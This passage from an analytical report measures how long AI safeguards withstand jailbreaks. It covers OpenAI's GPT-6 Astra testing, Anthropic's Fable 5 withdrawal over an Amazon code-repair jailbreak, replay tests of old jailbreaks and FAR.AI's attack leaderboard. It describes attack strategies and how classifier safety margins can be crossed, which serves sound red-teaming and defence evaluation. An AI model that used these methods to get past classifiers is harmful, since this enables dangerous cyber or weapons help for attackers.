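The jump partly reflects how OpenAI made the test. It had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those older models were bound to do badly. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To limit this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra also improved against separate attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation. The gain in the model's own refusals is therefore probably real, though smaller than the table suggests. Luna's scores are even weaker evidence of better defenses, because OpenAI notes that Luna may refuse more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

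OpenAI also attacked the complete system by replaying old cyber jailbreaks, presumably including UK AISI's, and trying systematic variations of known attacks. None of these attempts produced a working exploit that met OpenAI's criteria on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into increasingly powerful attacks. Testing variations was clearly better than replaying a jailbreak unchanged, because the GPT-5.6 repairs had probably left similar attacks working.

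The search for new methods did find more jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defenses against them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. These totals don't show which model OpenAI tested harder, because the 200,000 excludes the computing that the attacking models used, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient.

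Four private organizations also tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These required a jailbreak to get help that the policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the task. This is a better result than any OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI did not report the hours spent or the number of attempts, so the lower bound on how long the safeguards survive could be anywhere from days to months of work.

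Astra's testers may also have had less help. OpenAI mentions that they were told which stage of the safeguards blocked an attack, but the private teams testing GPT-5.6 could also read the safety reasoner's explanations. If Astra's testers could not, some of the improvement may come from their reduced access.

OpenAI lists UK AISI evaluations of Astra's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning, but the safeguards chapter reports no UK AISI jailbreak test. The chapter therefore doesn't show whether the people who broke GPT-5.6 in every round would have needed longer to break Astra.

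### Later models in the GPT-6 family

GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but the models themselves refuse more reliably. UK AISI had repeatedly bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards. Similar attacks on GPT-6 Sol would also have to overcome the model's stronger refusals, although the model still failed to refuse about a fifth of the cyber prompts in OpenAI's test.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has tested several of these models. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

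SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that the complete system had hidden. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong buyers. SecureBio received early access on October 26, delivered its first findings on October 30, and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version refused every request in the test, even with the classifiers off.

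Every version with the full safeguards had refused these requests, so customers would probably never have noticed the weakness. But an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. Testing each layer separately can reveal this kind of dependence, which a test of the whole system would miss. SecureBio's result covers one set of requests and doesn't measure how long the updated model would withstand an attacker who adapts.

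### Have the times lengthened?

For biological requests, the time UK AISI needed to jailbreak models grew from minutes to hours between 2024 and 2025, at least for the best-defended models. For cyber requests, the two dated tests show no further increase. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and often succeeded "within hours" against GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 may still have been harder to break, because UK AISI had extensive inside information and OpenAI had added new defenses, but "within hours" is too vague to tell.

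Astra's results give good reason to think it is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6, but the published tests don't measure how much longer a jailbreak would take. An increase from hours to days is plausible, given how much the model's refusals improved. But the evidence for it is indirect, and a team as skilled as UK AISI's could easily find a weakness that the private testers missed.

As models become more capable, their defenses must take longer to break, or attackers will gain more from the same effort and the risk will rise. Six hours spent on GPT-5.5 gave access to a model that rarely completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, while a similar effort on GPT-5.6 Sol gave access to one that usually did.

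OpenAI's models also change faster than outsiders can time them. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and released the next generation on November 17 (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Counting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI made at least eight releases in under seven months, or about one every 30 days, which is less time than the private testing of GPT-5.6 alone took.

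## The launch, withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Depending on the definition of a break, the original safeguards lasted about two days or had still not failed when the model came back.

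### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on the same day and use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public roughly the same capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

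Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The company also began storing all of the model's traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that a user spreads over many requests.

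### Testing before the launch

SC Media, citing the model's system card, reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks for particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more "dual-use", meaning useful to defenders as well as attackers. Several other groups also tested the safeguards.

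| Test | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two for particular tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, trying to create ransomware | 20 hours | No success (on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards) |
| Unnamed partner | Single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No help with harmful cyber requests |
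| UK AISI | A brief first round | Progress toward a universal jailbreak |

Other outside partners found a few jailbreaks. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a short hacking task and rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked it. Most of those tasks were easy, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic tasks.

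The bounty result gives only a lower bound on how long the defense can survive, and 1,000 hours is not an especially high one. Anthropic's previous production system had withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Successful participants in earlier tests averaged 27 to 50 hours each, so a total of 1,000 hours may include only a few people who worked that long.

UK AISI's result is the least reassuring. Its experts made progress in a short time, and they had found universal jailbreaks in earlier Anthropic systems. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks altogether. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale.

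### Pliny's claim

Within two days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

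Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but that the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. The company also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

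An outsider cannot settle the matter from either side's evidence, because Pliny's claim rests on Pliny's word and screenshots, and only Anthropic can read the records behind the rebuttal. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so that model may have written the answers that Anthropic disowned. If it did, the classifiers worked as intended. The system prompt matters least, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

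Like Pliny, Hall (2026) reported early success, writing in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on launch day.

### The Amazon report and the withdrawal

Most of the detailed timeline comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied heavily on unnamed sources. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
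|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells administration officials about a jailbreak |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
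| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

At least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive. Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports a stated fear that military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China could use the models.

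The directive covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The scale of the shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how severe the jailbreak was. A more limited order, or a working nationality check, could have left most American users with access.

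Amazon's calls came about two and a half days after the launch, but it is unknown how much work the jailbreak took. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that it was unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so its researchers may have known the underlying model better than an ordinary user.

### What the researchers found

The fullest outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties. Anthropic had sent her the Amazon report for an opinion. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

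A model has to find a flaw before repairing it. As Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to look for weak points in someone else's software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the withdrawal, describes the result as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts. These may be the same code, because a script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw.

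### The government's case

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the administration's account, which David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, posted on June 13. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious when it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

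The government's case therefore depends on the capabilities that the guardrails restrict. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it matters little that the first outputs to get past the guardrails were harmless, because later ones might be dangerous.

The administration had its own reasons to blame Anthropic. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic was also already suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied any connection.

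Some of the other reasons officials gave had little to do with the test results. One source complained to Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident". Axios also suggested, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

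### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new models.

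Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. But the claim is specific enough that others with the Amazon report can check it, and Amazon took part in the review that followed.

The comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs were not dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the method because the researchers used flaws that ordinary models could find. Their results cannot show whether the same method would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing this would require running the method on much harder code. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, but it has not described testing it this way.

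### Moussouris's reading

Moussouris disputed that there had been a bypass. In her view, the model was doing what defenders need, which is to find a flaw, fix it and confirm that the fix works. She argued that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying would only make the model worse at defense.

Her credentials are strong, and she told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quoted, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and her company helps others manage software flaws, which is harder if AI models refuse to discuss them. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That perception may explain why her opinion did not calm the dispute, but it is not evidence of whether she was right.

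About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that existing models, including Chinese ones, could review code similarly. Moussouris notes that the signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter shows how much defenders valued the model but adds little evidence about the jailbreak.

Amazon's interests are harder to interpret. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That makes it less likely that Amazon deliberately exaggerated, although as a large government contractor it also gains from being seen to report security risks. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

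### The safety margin

Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 relies on what it calls a safety margin. A classifier that blocked only clearly harmful requests would let some harmful ones through whenever it made a small mistake, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless. These extra blocked requests make up the margin, which was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

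A margin can limit what a jailbreak lets through. Suppose a classifier rates the risk of each request from 0 to 100, and requests rated 70 or above are harmful. The system blocks everything rated 40 or above, so the margin runs from 40 to 70. An attacker then finds a way of wording requests that lowers every rating by 20 points. A request to find an ordinary bug falls from 55 to 35 and gets through, but a request for a working attack falls from 85 to 65 and stays blocked. Without the margin, the system would block only requests rated 70 or above, and the request for a working attack would get through too.

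Real jailbreaks don't lower every rating by the same amount, and one that lowered some ratings by 50 points would cross the whole margin. A larger margin also produces more false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and the open letter said the cyber protections became a joke among security professionals on launch day.

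After the model's return, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
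| Benign | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic classes the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the margin. Most of it fits that description, since the researchers got repairs and located flaws that other models could find. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The demonstration may have been harmless because so many models could write it, but it still looks like output the classifiers were supposed to stop.

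### Why the same event is and isn't a break

The parties agree on most of the facts about what the model produced. They disagree mainly about what a break is.

| Definition of a break | Does the Amazon finding count? |
|---|---|
| Any help that the safeguards should block | Yes |
| Any way through the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Sacks) | Yes, and a serious one |
| Misuse of the model for something other than defense (Moussouris) | No |
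| Meaningful help with a high-risk activity (Anthropic, in its reply to Pliny) | No, because weaker models could do the same |
| A universal jailbreak | No |

If a jailbreak means getting something past the safeguards, which is the broadest definition and the closest to the ordinary meaning, the safeguards lasted at most two and a half days. Schneier (2026) uses this definition in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that people had bypassed the restriction on using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. That wording goes further than the Amazon evidence, which includes no attack on a real target, but "within days" is a fair description of the timing.

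Anthropic reported on June 30, three weeks after the launch, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The time to find one is therefore censored, meaning that only a lower bound is known. The public had been able to attack the model for only about three and a half days, so it would be misleading to count the whole period as three weeks of public testing. Expert red-teamers continued during the withdrawal, but Anthropic did not say how many hours they worked.

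Anthropic had already distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones at launch, when it warned that narrow ones were likely. But it published its detailed list of categories only after the dispute. If the list had been public on June 9, Amazon and the government could have checked the finding against it before deciding how to respond.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behavior described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the information that gets through in the few remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

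Like OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.5, this was a replay test, so it did not measure how well the classifier blocks new attacks. Even against the same technique, a small failure rate can matter when attempts are easy to repeat. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts might attract attention, since Anthropic monitors traffic for patterns of misuse.

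The repair also takes little away from an attacker, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the flaws described in the Amazon report. The repair matters more if the technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders, although Anthropic did not say how much less. Her claim that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed is less well supported, at least for the exact technique in the report.

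CAISI, the US government's testing center, examined the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government had forced a version off the market that its own testers rated highly. But their assessment is available only in Anthropic's words, with no details of the hours spent, the number of attempts or the definition of success, so it doesn't help measure how long the safeguards survived.

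The controls ended 18 days after the directive. In earlier experiments, Anthropic had retrained and evaluated classifiers within hours, so most of that time probably went to reviewing the evidence, testing the new safeguards and negotiating. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and to share significant jailbreaks quickly.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

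The dispute convinced Anthropic that the industry needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

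A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
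- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, had no available fix, or became more dangerous when combined with other jailbreaks.

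Reviewers measure capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, since Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

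### Scoring the Amazon finding

The scores below are the author's own reading of the public facts and not an official rating.

| Axis | Author's own reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Other models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | Above zero | The technique worked on several flaws, but produced only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | The request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterward |
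| Discoverability | Full score | News reports described the technique |
| Level | CJS-0 | Scoring stops when capability gain is zero |

This result depends almost entirely on capability gain. If the technique had led Fable 5 to even a few flaws that other models could not find, the gain would be above zero and the other scores would count, so the technique's simplicity and publicity would raise its severity. The scale therefore doesn't resolve the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic, but it shows that the most useful thing to measure is how the technique performs on flaws that weaker models miss.

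The comparison with other tools is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but less suitable for measuring how long a defense lasts. A jailbreak could get past every classifier on the first day and still be rated CJS-0 if the answers were available elsewhere. A jailbreak can also become less severe as other models improve, even though the defense has not changed. A record of survival times should therefore include the date of each bypass and its severity at the time.

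Anthropic also had an interest in how the scale turned out. It drafted the scale's rules after the withdrawal, and they put the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal at the lowest level. Amazon's involvement provides some protection against bias, since its researchers reported the jailbreak, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

### After the return

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The program can speed up repairs, but Anthropic reviews the submissions itself, so the question of who decides what counts as a jailbreak remains unsettled.

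On July 24, Pliny claimed to have a "universal" jailbreak but withheld the method, so Pliny's word is the only evidence for it. Keeping a working method private can be responsible, because publishing it would help attackers before the developer could respond. But without an independent test, outsiders can't tell whether the method works on a wide range of harmful requests or is "universal" in some weaker sense, such as getting past the model's own refusals on many topics. Unless someone confirms the method, July 24 can't be used as the end of Fable 5's survival time.

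Anthropic then changed a different part of the defense, the biology classifier. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic wanted to release the model before finishing a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

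The change mostly benefits people asking about health or studying biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research.

But the narrower margin may make the biology safeguards easier to break. If the blocking threshold in the earlier example were 60 instead of 40, the system would still block the disguised request for a working attack, but by only five points instead of 25. A more accurate classifier could make up for the smaller margin by being harder to fool, but the announcement includes no figures on hours of attack testing that would show whether this one does. Anthropic reported the 1,000-hour bounty as a test of the cyber classifiers, so it doesn't show this either.

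Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with additional biology and cyber safeguards on the public version and a separate Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 came out in November. The bounty and the Amazon report both covered an earlier model, so neither shows how long Fable 5.2's safeguards last. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

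## Old jailbreaks tried on new models

Anthropic checked its repair of Fable 5 by retrying one known technique. Outsiders do the same on a larger scale when a new model comes out, running jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, either unchanged or slightly varied. These replay tests take little effort because testers don't have to invent the attacks.

A defense has no survival time if an old jailbreak works on the new model, since the attack is older than the model. If every old jailbreak fails, the survival time is still unknown, because nobody has measured how long it would take to invent a new one. Replaying old jailbreaks is therefore a minimum test, and a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

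### The same jailbreak on two DeepSeek models

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked.

A jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of the later model, published in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. With the old jailbreak, the team succeeded on 100% of the requests after about 15 minutes of effort.

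Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time, but both needed control over more of the model's input than a single user message. The old public jailbreak was quicker and more successful than either, and easier for an ordinary user to copy. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The 15 minutes don't include the time the jailbreak's inventor spent on V3.2, but a new attacker doesn't have to repeat that work. V4-Pro is open-weight, so DeepSeek could block the jailbreak on its own service but not in copies that other people run.

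Test results depend heavily on which old attacks are used. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave V4-Pro a score of 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks from a standard research benchmark. Both results can be correct, because a model can resist most of the attacks in a benchmark and still fail completely against one that the benchmark leaves out. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so the single public prompt matters more than the high average.

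### 0DIN's catalog

0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty program for AI systems, keeps a catalog of known jailbreaks and runs all of them on each new model as soon as it comes out. Hall published the counts for three Anthropic models in June 2026.

| Model | Known jailbreaks that still worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | At least 11 |

The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. Hall does not say how much of the catalog 0DIN had run. Assuming 0DIN ran the jailbreaks in random order, Fable 5 would be no better than Opus 4.8 only if 0DIN had run less than about an eighth of the catalog. The improvement is therefore probably real, though smaller than the drop from 91 to 11.

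The counts are harder to interpret in absolute terms because Hall does not report the size of the catalog, the rule for deciding that a jailbreak "worked", or the kinds of harmful help the jailbreaks obtained. One jailbreak that obtained instructions for a nerve agent would matter much more than eleven that obtained a rude joke.

The drop may also come more from fixes for particular attacks than from general robustness. 0DIN pays researchers to find jailbreaks and disclose them responsibly, so Anthropic may have known about many of the attacks in the catalog and trained against them. Models often do much better on attacks that their developers could have seen. F5, a security company, describes a study in which the screening model Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of attacks from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. F5 noticed the same pattern when it tested general-purpose models.

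0DIN has a commercial interest too. It sells a scanner that runs this kind of test, and Hall recommends it in the post and invites readers to request a trial. Hall also blames Fable 5's withdrawal on Pliny's jailbreak, although the most detailed reporting traces it to Amazon's jailbreak. But 0DIN emphasized that Anthropic's models were improving, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to frighten customers.

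### Reports from launch week

Security companies often announce a jailbreak within days of a model's release. These announcements give a date and a target, but many include only one or two harmful answers as evidence.

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, having trained it to reason about OpenAI's safety rules before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI (2025) reported that this made o3-mini perform as well as the best models on certain tests, including resistance to known jailbreaks. Less than a week after the release, Eran Shimony of the security company CyberArk got the model to teach him how to write an exploit for a Windows security component, as Nelson reported in *Dark Reading*.

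Shimony's result shows that a specialist could get past the model's training within a week on one cyber request, but not how many hours he needed or whether his method worked on other requests. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which was only that the model matched other models against known jailbreaks.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In training, it rewarded the model for giving as much help as it safely could, rather than teaching it simply to comply or refuse. OpenAI calls this approach safe completion. According to SC Media, at least three groups said they had jailbroken the model within a day and obtained detailed instructions for building explosives. One was the security company Tenable (2025).

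The security company NeuralTrust also jailbroke GPT-5 within 24 hours of its release, combining its own jailbreak with a second technique. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise* notes that the same researchers had broken xAI's Grok 4 within two days of its release. Trying a method on launch day that has already worked on other models is close to a replay test. The 24 hours mostly reflect how quickly the team started, and the working time may have been much shorter.

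An OpenAI spokesperson had said that GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. Testers spent those hours finding problems across many topics for OpenAI to fix, not measuring how long the finished model would withstand attacks, so the figure is compatible with a break on the first day. The reports of explosives instructions are also weak evidence about GPT-5's defenses against biological requests, which developers often guard against more heavily.

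The startup SPLX tested GPT-5 more broadly, with over 1,000 adversarial prompts. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reports that 89% of the attacks succeeded when the model had no system prompt. In that condition, GPT-5 scored 11 overall, compared with 29 for the older GPT-4o. Adding a basic system prompt raised GPT-5's score to 57.

The score with a system prompt matters most for a company building a customer service assistant. For deliberate misuse, the score without one is more relevant, because people who pay for direct access to the model write the system prompt themselves and can leave it out.

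Launch-week reports are also a biased sample. The companies that publish them sell security products, and a company that fails to break a new model has little reason to announce it. The reports are good evidence that a break is possible, but they can't show how common breaks are or which of two models is stronger. Someone would have to run the same attacks on several models and publish the failed attacks as well as the successful ones to show that.

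### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

FAR.AI tried old jailbreaks on new models in July 2026. Its test included Grok 4.5, which had been out for at most about three weeks, because Grok 4.3 was still xAI's latest model when the first round of testing began on June 29.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks, though DeepSeek evidently had not. Software then combined the techniques into complete attacks. More than 100 million valid combinations exist, so the team drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500.

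The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each field were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious.

The team tested in stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least half of a further 24. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that reached the 75% threshold as universal. An answer counted only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and included at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

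| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Someone choosing attacks at random would need to try about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the red-teamer chooses the attacks, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2, mostly because the red-teamer leaves out techniques that seldom work. Expert-guided and random attacks did best in the same fields, so experience made the search faster but didn't reveal a different set of weaknesses.

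The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose. xAI seems to have strengthened the defense for biology but not for the other fields.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, even though 0DIN had found that 91 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8. Both results could be true of Opus 4.8 in the same month if most of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on only a few requests or on less dangerous topics.

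### How grading errors affect the counts

The automated graders' 23.6% miss rate matters because an attack must reach a 75% success rate to count as universal. If the graders miss that share of successes uniformly, an attack that works on 90% of requests would have a recorded success rate of about 69% and would not count as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded rate of 75%.

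The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly across requests, because the team did find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But the fact that it found none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of strong biology safeguards than it appears, and the two models may be less of an exception than they seem.

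The zeros for the strongest models look more reliable. Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after resolving disagreements, found no jailbreaks that the graders had missed. The check didn't include the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was too small to detect a rare attack that works well, but it gave no sign that the graders had missed many jailbreaks.

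### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI published two kinds of cost estimate, which explains some figures that seem to conflict. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its launch announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, while the appendix to the technical report puts it at $206. The $24 and the $58 are simple averages, which divide the money spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The appendix instead estimates what one attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

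expected cost = price per query × queries per attack tested × attacks tested before one succeeds

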